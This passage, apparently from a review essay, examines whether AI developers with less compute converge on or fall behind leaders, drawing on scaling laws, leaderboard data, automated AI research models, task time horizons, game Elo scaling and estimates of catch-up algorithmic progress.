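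These models treat each developer's spending as given. In a game constructed by Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, developers choose how much to invest in each of several abilities, such as coding and mathematics. Each wants to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible and counts its costs against its wins. Raman and colleagues do not expect competition to guarantee convergence, because investment may diverge or some developers may remain better at turning it into results. They prove that all the gaps close under two conditions:

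- The return on further investment falls towards zero for every developer as its total investment grows.
- Developers improve most where they are furthest behind. Formally, if one multiplies each gap by the improvement made in that ability and adds up the products, the total must be at least some fixed fraction β of the sum of the squared gaps.

Both conditions are necessary to the argument. Suppose a follower makes up half of its gap in every round while the leader gains ten points. The gap settles at 20 points, because the follower then also gains ten points per round. It closes only if the leader's gains dwindle, which the first condition ensures.

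They show that the second condition holds if a developer that trails in some ability can still improve it at a rate that depends on how far behind it is, and if the cost of extra investment doesn't climb too steeply. That is plausible for a developer that hasn't tried methods its rivals already use, but less so for one that has tried them and lacks the compute to go further.

To see whether developers behave this way, Raman and colleagues used ratings from LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Between March 2024 and September 2026, a developer that was ten points further behind the best rival in a category improved by 4.8 points more with its next release. The comparison is between categories and allows for each developer's usual strengths, so it shows that developers repair their weak spots, but not that developers with little compute catch up overall.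 More directly, the distance from the top model to the tenth-ranked one fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the number of developers within 100 points of the top grew 2.4-fold. Those figures fit convergence, but the ratings don't include training compute, and the tenth-ranked model may belong to a very rich company.

### How much of the progress do followers share?

In the $1,000 example, the follower catches up because better hardware and algorithms give it a 3.92-fold improvement every year at no extra cost. Diminishing returns alone would not close the gap. Without those improvements, the follower's reducible loss would stay at 0.85 while the leader's fell towards zero, so the gap would grow towards 0.85.

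Pilz and colleagues doubt that every developer gets access to new advances. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers don't publish their advances, the advances spread through leaks, staff who change employers, and rivals who make the same discovery. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, which probably cost their internal teams less than they cost outsiders.

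The model can show how much this matters. Suppose that the leader still gets the full 2.8-fold algorithmic gain each year, but the follower gets less:

| Yearly algorithmic gain that reaches the follower | Peak gap in loss | Time of peak | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (everything) | 0.20 | 3.3 years | 0.09 |
| 1.67-fold (half, on a logarithmic scale) | 0.34 | 4.1 years | 0.21 |
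| None | 0.55 | 5.8 years | 0.49 |

Fogelson and colleagues are right that the gap eventually closes as long as shared progress doesn't stop altogether. In the bottom row, the follower still benefits from cheaper hardware, so the gap does close, but it takes about 43 years to fall to 0.09. If all progress is shared, it reaches that level within ten years.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the progress is private. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then used a regression to divide the differences in score among compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. The release period represents shared progress because it captures what improved for everyone.

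Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the yearly factor is roughly 3.5, somewhat more than the 2.8 that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. This supports their model. Developers also differed in efficiency. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Some of that advantage may come from other developers' models, because Mertens and colleagues count using another model as a teacher among a developer's own techniques.

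Private technique mattered much less among the best models. Compute accounted for 80–90% of their performance, and the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers without growing access to compute will probably fall behind at the frontier. This is compatible with convergence in loss, but it means that a follower on a flat budget can't count on clever methods to keep up with the best models.

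The regression estimates a single efficiency advantage for each developer over the whole period. A constant advantage doesn't prevent convergence, because a leader that is always 60 times as efficient is further along the same curve, as if it had 60 times the compute. Convergence could fail if the leader's private methods keep improving faster than the shared ones, but the regression can't detect this because it treats each developer's advantage as fixed.

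### Can a lead feed on itself?

A leader's private methods might improve faster if its models do the research. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a 2023 footnote that leaders could deploy more numerous and more capable automated workers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that in this way "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

The automation is well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for its own work. AI systems wrote a few per cent of its approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. They carried out 1% of its research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

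Whether this makes a lead compound depends on two opposing effects. Better algorithms let a developer run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Chan and colleagues model both effects for the case where AI systems do all the research. In their equation, the yearly growth rate of A, the efficiency of a developer's algorithms, is proportional to A^d. The exponent d is positive if the extra research effort outweighs the growing difficulty, and negative if it doesn't. Averaging historical estimates from three areas of AI research gives d = 0.39.

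Take two developers with equal compute, where the leader's algorithms are twice as efficient as the follower's. Neither learns anything from the other, and the follower needs 4.5 months for its first doubling, which is the recent pace. The leader's efficiency, as a multiple of the follower's, then develops as follows:

| d | At the start | After 4.5 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
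| −0.39 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.39 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 14 |

The time lag is 4.5 months throughout the table, because the follower retraces the leader's path at the same speed. When d is positive, the path gets steeper, so the same 4.5 months contain more and more progress. A follower could truthfully say it is no further behind in time than a year ago, even though the leader's advantage has grown sevenfold.

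For a while, concave returns limit how much the leader's efficiency advantage widens the capability gap. A fourteenfold advantage in efficiency has the same effect as a fourteenfold compute ratio, which by the earlier slopes is 10 to 13 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from about three at the start. This doesn't last, because with d = 0.39 the equation makes the leader's efficiency infinite after about 14 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is physically impossible, and the true curve must bend before then.

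The value of d is also very uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible estimates includes negative values. The estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

Current AI systems seem to fall short of the point where progress accelerates by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that to reach that point, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, and they think it is rising. In a note published by the AI evaluation group METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they can't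 rule out a substantial acceleration.

A loop below the threshold can still help the leader. At 9%, against a threshold of 15%, each improvement in efficiency indirectly leads to another 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. Together, they add up to 2.5 times the original improvement. If the loop kept that strength and the leader kept its discoveries to itself, a lasting advantage in staff or computing power would eventually produce an efficiency lead 2.5 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as it would without automated research.

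The leader also has to keep its best models to itself. Once it sells access to a model, followers can use that model for their own research, and the leader's remaining advantage is the time it had the model before release.

The main objection to a compounding lead is that ideas have to be tested, and tests use compute. A thousand automated researchers sharing one cluster may spend most of their time waiting for it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether research labour can replace experimental compute. They estimated staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became cheaper relative to labour, so a company that could substitute one for the other should have shifted strongly towards compute.

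The elasticity of substitution measures how well researchers can replace compute. If it is above one, more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding researchers without more compute eventually achieves almost nothing. The paper's first model gave an estimate of 2.58, which would let the loop run.

The second model assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest training run. The number of these experiments that the company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Under this assumption, the estimate of how easily labour can replace experiments fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero means that labour cannot replace experiments at all. Better algorithms don't raise the number of experiments relative to the training run,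 because they reduce the compute needed for both by the same proportion.

The 27 observations, one per company and year, can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. A constant error in the ratio would be harmless, but both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Chan and colleagues add that researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments, and that automated researchers could work on improving extrapolation.

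If experiments do have to be near full size, the leader's larger stock of chips helps its research less than one might expect. A leader with ten times the follower's compute for both research and training can run only as many full-size experiments as the follower, because each of its experiments uses ten times as much compute. It could run ten times as many only if it experimented at the follower's scale.

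## When does a small gap in loss become a large gap in what models can do?

A leader's model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a loss only 0.043 lower than a follower's trained with 10²⁵. Customers care about how often a model fails at a job, how long a job they can give it, and sometimes whether it beats a rival's model. The same tenfold gap in compute can be negligible on one of these measures and decisive on another.

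### From loss to success rates

Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, averaged over tokens, it converts back into one. Fogelson and colleagues set aside the floor and treat the reducible loss, L, as the model's error per token. The chance of getting one token right is then e^(−L), and the chance of completing a task of T tokens without a mistake is:

success = e^(−L × T)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has 1.43 times the leader's reducible loss. Multiplying L by 1.43 raises the success rate to the power of 1.43, whatever the length of the task. The two success rates then compare as follows:

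| Leader's success rate | Follower's success rate | Gap (percentage points) | Follower's failures for each failure by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% | 0.9 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 6.3 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 37% | 12.9 | 1.26 |
| 90% | 86% | 4.0 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.4 | 1.43 |
| 99.9% | 99.86% | 0.04 | 1.43 |

The gap never exceeds 13 points, which it reaches when the leader succeeds 44% of the time.

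These figures assume that every token is equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The first assumption is the least realistic, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Sums make up a tiny share of what people write, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict their answers. A model that has learned them may have almost the same average loss as one that hasn't, yet do far better on a mathematics test. The ratio of 1.43 is therefore a baseline to compare with measured ratios, some of which are much larger.

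### Why benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve

As both developers scale up, they move down the table, and the gap between their success rates is small, then large, then small again. The size of the gap depends on the average number of mistakes per attempt. Suppose the leader makes 30% fewer mistakes than the follower. When the follower averages five mistakes per attempt and the leader 3.5, nearly every attempt fails for both, and their success rates are 0.7% and 3%. When the averages are one and 0.7, many attempts fail because of a single mistake, and the rates are 37% and 50%. When the averages are 0.05 and 0.035, most attempts contain no mistakes, and the rates are 95% and 97%.

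Each developer's success rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Researchers have fitted such curves to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The size of the gap in the steep part of the curve depends on the benchmark. Given the slopes that Ho and colleagues measured, a developer with a tenth of the compute scores at most ten points lower on WinoGrande, and the maximum gap is larger on benchmarks with steeper curves.

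A longer task has the same curve further to the right. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the expected number of mistakes, and it takes about 87 times as much compute to halve them again. The gap can therefore close on an old test while it opens on a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores and asked how often a model would answer two or five questions correctly in a row. The more answers the task required, the longer the leader's advantage lasted. (The advantage also had a lower peak, but only because their fitted curve stopped at 80% for a single question, which caps five in a row at 33%.)

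### Counting errors by factors of ten

In the table's last row, the follower trails by only 0.04 percentage points but fails 1.43 times as often. Engineers who care about rare failures describe reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the base-ten logarithm of one divided by the error rate. Once errors are rare, the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

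With the exponent of 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.155 of a nine. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore stays 0.155 of a nine behind, however reliable both models become. The gap widens if the compute ratio grows. A whole extra nine takes almost three million times as much compute. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that nines, rather than percentages, may be the natural scale for capability. They point out that the scale Ho and colleagues derived from benchmarks is also linear in the logarithm of compute.

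Whether to count errors in percentage points or in factors of ten depends on what an error costs. Suppose a company uses a model to process a million invoices a year. The leader's model, which is right 99.9% of the time, makes 1,000 mistakes, and the follower's makes 1,430. After both cut their errors tenfold, the leader's makes 100 and the follower's makes 143. If each mistake costs the same to fix, the follower's disadvantage has shrunk by nine-tenths, and a small discount would make up for it. But the company may trust the more reliable models with invoices ten times as large, and then the follower's extra mistakes cost as much as before. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harmful behaviour by AI systems, which could become rarer while each instance does more damage.

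They also compare two software engineers who use coding agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. One checks the agent's work at regular intervals and wants the work done between checks to be correct. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can complete with a tolerable risk of failure.

Fogelson and colleagues used trends in METR's data to project how the leader's and follower's models would perform. In their example, the leader triples its spending every year, the follower's spending is flat, and both start at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. After four years, the leader's model completes 89% of one-hour tasks and the follower's completes 56%. After eight years, they complete 99.8% and 92%, so the gap has fallen from 33 points to 7. Between years four and eight, however, the leader's task time horizon grows from 8.5 times the follower's to 73 times. These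 figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but the same underlying curve produces both the narrowing gap in success rates and the widening gap in time horizons.

### Long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula for the longest task that a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the user wants the whole task to succeed with probability s, the number of steps is:

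H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a leader that gets 99% of steps right can manage 69 steps, and a follower with 1.43 times the error rate can manage 48. If the leader improves to 99.9% and the follower's error rate is still 1.43 times as high, they can manage 693 and 485 steps. The gap in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.4 to 0.04 percentage points, while the gap in length grows from 21 steps to 208. The follower's horizon is 30% shorter in both cases.

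By the same formula, a model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96% doubles its horizon each time. Someone who tested only single steps would see progress slowing down, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

To see how real models behave, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning.

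All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time, so a one-turn test would have shown hardly any difference between these models. Over many turns, they differed a great deal. The accuracy of the best one, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns, and smaller models failed sooner. The benefit of size did not appear to taper off, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a scaling law.

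The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes, so they edited the record of earlier answers. The more errors they put into the record, the worse the model did on later turns. Larger models did better than smaller ones when a long record contained no errors, but errors in the record hurt them at least as much. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness.

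Reasoning also let models complete far longer tasks. When the researchers supplied all the words at once, the largest models that answered without reasoning could look up and add no more than about six numbers with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. All three were leading models of 2025 from companies with very large computing budgets, yet GPT-5 could add about 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training compute is clearly not the only thing that determines how long a task a model can complete.

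Tasks that people do for a living also vary in difficulty, and the risk of failure may change during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. The horizon at 80% success should then be about a third of the horizon at 50%. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it is nearer a fifth. Ord has since withdrawn the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk falls during a task.

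Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve cannot settle the matter. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce the same curve. The follower's handicap differs between the two explanations:

- If tasks vary in difficulty and the risk within each is constant, 1.43 times the risk still shortens the follower's horizon by 30%. On tasks of a length that the leader completes half the time, the follower succeeds 42% of the time.
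- If the risk falls during a task, at the rates that Zhao cites for leading models, the follower succeeds 37% of the time, but its horizon is 33–45% shorter. The later minutes carry little risk, so the follower has to drop more of them to bring its total risk down to the leader's.

Both explanations assume that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on a chain of small calculations, each of which used the previous result. Qwen3-8B got every step of a 24-step chain right in 87% of runs, but it got the same 24 steps right in only 72% when they began a 48-step chain. Most of that drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. So early steps become harder when they are part of a longer task. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models degrade less over long inputs, so this effect probably widens the gap between leader and follower.

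### Measured horizons

We need measurements to tell whether these complications add up to a large or a small correction. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other time horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute.

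The time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. A single exponent for both model families explained 91% of the variation that remained after the researchers allowed for differences in level between families and benchmarks. With that exponent, a tenfold deficit in compute shortens the follower's horizon by 65%, more than twice the 30% in the baseline. If the leader succeeds half the time on three-hour tasks, the follower succeeds half the time on tasks of about an hour. The follower would succeed on 29% of the three-hour tasks if its success rate fell with task length as gradually as it does in METR's curve.

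If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error per step, the errors that matter on these tasks fall with an exponent about three times that of reducible loss. We would expect this if average loss understates improvement on the few tokens that determine whether a task succeeds.

In the formula from Ho and colleagues, the effect is larger still, and a tenfold step multiplies the horizon by about four. The two estimates are not independent, because both rely on Llama 3.1. Whitfill and colleagues also call their evidence limited, because it comes from two model families and the line levels off towards the top. Part of the levelling may arise because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Correcting for this improved the fit from 91% to 95%. A curve with a gradually falling slope fitted better again, at 97%.

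If log time horizon rises in a straight line with log compute, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute always falls short of the leader's horizon by the same fraction, and the gap in hours grows as both improve. If the slope keeps falling as compute grows, that fraction shrinks.

### Contests

In a contest, a developer gains from being even slightly better than its rival. Board games provide the cleanest evidence. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on small boards of the strategy game Hex. Their Elo ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until they approached perfect play. In Elo, the rating system chess players use, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

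Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with about 2,000 agents trained on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. They showed that a straight line in Elo is equivalent to a simple rule for the leader's expected score, where a draw counts as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + r^(−α))

Here r is the compute ratio and α depends on the game. They measured an α of 0.55 for both of their games and calculated roughly 1.3 from Jones's results for Hex. A leader with twice the compute would therefore take 59% of the points in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. With ten times the compute, it would take 78% and 95%.

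Until play is nearly perfect, the leader's share of the points in games against the follower depends only on the compute ratio. It therefore does not shrink as both sides scale up, unlike the gap on a fixed test. The strongest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that never makes a mistake, and a 10-point Elo lead earns only 51% of the game points. Neumann and Gros found that their networks' loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver did not reliably predict how playing strength scaled.

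A player with less training compute can recover some strength by calculating for longer before each move, but it needs that extra compute in every game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) recounts Jones's finding that the amount of playing compute needed to make up for less training compute is predictable.

A slight edge can also win most of the reward if the contest repeats. A trader who wins 51% of independent rounds has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. Pilz and colleagues' main example is algorithmic trading, where a marginal advantage in speed is enough to exploit tiny market inefficiencies before anyone else does. They also cite law, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument, and entertainment, where producers compete for limited attention. In those fields the facts of a case or the taste of an audience also affect the outcome, so a slightly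 better model should matter less than in trading.

At the extreme, a buyer awards a single contract to whichever model scores highest. Fogelson and colleagues note that the leader then wins the whole contract, even if its advantage is too small to matter for the work. A small increase in compute can also let a rival overtake the leader. If scores depend partly on luck, a developer's expected reward depends on its chance of winning, as in the Elo formula.

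The effect of a gap depends as much on the opponent as on the game. Chess engines have continued to improve, and a stronger engine still beats a weaker one. But an engine running on a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion. For anyone who wants to beat a human, or to find the mistakes in a club player's game, the strongest engine is almost no more useful than the one on the phone. A tenfold deficit in compute would decide a match between two engines, but most of the people who use them wouldn't notice it.

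### Threshold capabilities

Many uses require a certain level of capability and gain little from more. Pilz and colleagues mention a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands. Better recognition of rare words would not make it more useful. A content filter that already catches most harmful phrases also has little room to improve.

A small deficit can disqualify a developer whose system falls just below a required threshold. If a hospital will accept only a system with at least 99% accuracy, a follower at 98.6% loses the contract to a leader at 99%. To qualify, the follower needs ten times the compute or an equivalent improvement in its methods.

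Models also gain some capabilities quickly once they get close. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get a three-digit answer right one time in eight. If it gets each digit right 90% of the time, it will get nearly three answers in four right. Pilz and colleagues cite three-digit addition as a task on which large language models have improved abruptly. They also cite chatbots, which became a product only when models could write coherent text. The first developer to reach such a threshold may have a monopoly until falling training costs let others reach it.

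For a threshold capability, the follower's deficit is therefore a delay, which matters fully until the follower crosses the threshold too and hardly at all after that. Fogelson and colleagues argue that some dangerous capabilities work this way, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon. Most of the potential for harm may exist as soon as a model can do this reliably, and it spreads as cheaper models reach the same level. Other kinds of misuse resemble contests because they have no such limit. For example, attackers can keep reaching more targets or adapting faster to a defender.

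### Which measure fits which use

The table assumes that the leader always has ten times the follower's compute and that nothing else separates them.

| Kind of use | Measure that fits | Does the follower's deficit matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks with a fixed standard, such as answering routine questions | Success rate | Moderately while the leader often fails; very little once both models are near 100% |
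| High-volume work, such as processing invoices | Number of failures, multiplied by the cost of each | The follower fails about 1.4 times as often; this fades unless the cost of a failure grows |
| Long tasks without supervision | Task time horizon | Yes; the horizon is 30% shorter on the simplest assumptions and 65–75% shorter on the measured slopes |
| Contests against other models, such as trading | Win rate or Elo | Yes, until both models are close to perfect play |
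| Contests against people, such as chess | Win rate against the best human | Not once the follower's model is strong enough |
| A single prize for the best model | Rank | Yes, however small the gap |
| Capabilities that matter at a fixed level | Date of crossing the threshold | Yes, until the follower crosses it |

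## How many months behind does less compute put a follower?

A follower reaches the leader's present level once its effective compute has grown enough. If its effective compute multiplies by G every year, it grows by a factor of G^T in T years. The follower matches the model that the leader has today when G^T equals the compute ratio, R. Taking logarithms gives the time lag in years:

T = ln R / ln G

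The training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Suppose the follower's compute grows at the same pace, and better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for any given level by a factor of three a year. G is then 5 × 3 = 15, and a tenfold deficit puts the follower ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years behind, or about 10 months.

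The formula does not depend on how capability rises with compute. The follower passes through the same capability levels as the leader, in the same order, whether the curve is steep or nearly flat. Diminishing returns can therefore shrink the capability gap without shortening the lag. The formula does assume that both developers have equally good methods at any given time.

It also uses the follower's growth rate, because the follower is the one that has to reach the leader's present level. If the follower's compute only doubles each year while the leader's grows fivefold, G is 6 for the follower, which needs 15 months to get there. The leader passed the follower's present level only 10 months ago, so measuring the lag from the leader's record underestimates the wait.

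### A general slowdown lengthens the lag

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and training runs can't grow faster than the supply of chips forever. The table gives the lag in months if everyone's compute grows at today's pace, at the pace of chip sales, or not at all. Algorithms and data improve threefold a year in every row.

| Yearly growth in everyone's compute | Compute ratio of 3.5 | Compute ratio of 10 | Compute ratio of 25 |
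|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 2.5-fold | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| None | 14 | 25 | 35 |

If compute stopped growing everywhere, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 25 months behind instead of 10. The gap between their models would not widen, though, because the leader would still have ten times the follower's effective compute. The gap in loss would keep shrinking as algorithms improved.

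A follower's lag is the capability gap divided by the speed of progress, so the same gap means a longer lag when progress is slower. Similarly, two cars a hundred metres apart are three seconds apart at 120 kilometres an hour and twelve seconds apart at 30. During a slowdown, a follower can therefore fall a year or more further behind even though the leader's advantage on any actual task stays the same or shrinks.

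### Catching up is faster than leading

The threefold figure describes progress in general, and a follower may progress faster. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in 2026. A tenfold compute deficit would produce a longer lag if followers' progress were only threefold.

Progress at the frontier is the extra capability that better methods give the leader, for a given growth in compute. It is hard to measure because researchers need to know how much compute it would take to match this year's best system using last year's methods. Nobody trains that model, so they have to estimate its compute by extrapolating from smaller ones. Catch-up progress is easier to observe, by finding the first model to reach a certain score and then the later models that reached it with less compute.

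A follower can catch up faster because it can use published recipes, knows that the level is achievable, and can train on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). The first model to reach a level also often uses more compute than necessary, because a developer in a hurry can add compute instead of refining its methods.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the catch-up rate far above 3× per year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models released between 2023 and 2025 with the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Scher then fitted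 a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and its slope gives the yearly saving in compute at that level.

Twelve levels had enough models to fit a line, and each line uses at most eight models. Eight of the lines imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5 to 30 a year, but the full range is 2 to 30,000. The median is 16. Scher also calculated a geometric mean, weighting each level by judgement, and got 57, which the title rounds to 60. Scher's own estimate, which also takes earlier studies into account, is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

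A follower on a flat budget closes a tenfold compute deficit in about 25 months at a rate of 3, 10 months at a rate of 16, and 7 months at a rate of 60. At the two ends of Scher's interval, it takes 40 months and 5 months.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the same developer, Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³, an elevenfold saving, equivalent to 47-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and produced about seven times as much text to complete the index. Generating that extra text offset part of the saving in training computation.

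### Objections, replies and two forecasts

Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that two models largely determined the result. Many people thought Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so Shah argued that the next models to match them were bound to look efficient. Shah wanted separate estimates for catching up with models like those and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah withdrew the claim but thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of what was effectively one data point.

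The spread across levels was Shah's other main reason for distrust. When Scher included models with poorly known compute, one line implied a yearly factor of more than 10¹⁶. Such figures arise when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Nobody discovers better methods that fast; the two companies had been using compute with different efficiency all along. Scher replied that the method can't support an exact number, but that even its lower results mostly exceed a factor of three a year.

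Shah also gave reasons to think the rate too high:

- Developers of later models may have tuned them more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Scher accepted both points.
- Later models are more likely to reason at length, so their training compute understates what a user pays for a given result. Scher thought this mattered little for dangerous uses, where the cost of running a model is small next to what an attacker can afford. Shah thought it did matter for ordinary commercial work.

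Missing data may bias the rate too. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, but it isn't in the data because there is no good estimate of its compute. Including it would have made that line less steep. Shah eventually agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up.

In September 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations of training. Scher predicted that within a year some model would score 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentieth as much. Shah predicted it would take about 3 × 10²³, a thirteenth as much. Scher's forecast was ambitious, since it required a model as good as DeepSeek's to be trained with a quarter of the compute used for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

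The deadline has passed, but it is not publicly known whether either forecast came true. Finding out would require a reliable compute figure for the smallest qualifying model and a score on the 2025 version of the index, whose makeup Scher expected to change. Even a clear result would have done little to show which forecast was better, because each one's central figure lies well inside the other's 80% interval. For a follower on a flat budget, the two figures imply lags of 9 and 11 months.

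### Why published rates differ

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and training token becomes more effective every year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 1.8 to 5.3 across the interval.

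Their estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and most of what turned language models into useful assistants. It also assumes every developer had equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, the first author, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026 and called a later criticism of that assumption potentially devastating. If developers with more compute also had better methods, the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published rate.

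Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that other rates of similar size measure different things, so their similarity is not confirmation. One is the eight-month halving time. Another is a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which seems to include engineering that keeps chips busy. If a company buys more chips and its use of their capacity drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% achieve a 1.5-fold improvement. Counting that improvement as well as the new chips in full counts the same gain twice. A third rate, of about threefold a year, describes the falling cost of running models, which Byrnes attributes mostly to small models learning from ever better large ones. Only savings in training compute belong in the lag formula.

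Byrnes, who claims no experience of training language models, illustrates the difference with nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes's rough breakdown is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by 40-fold, or 1.7-fold a year.

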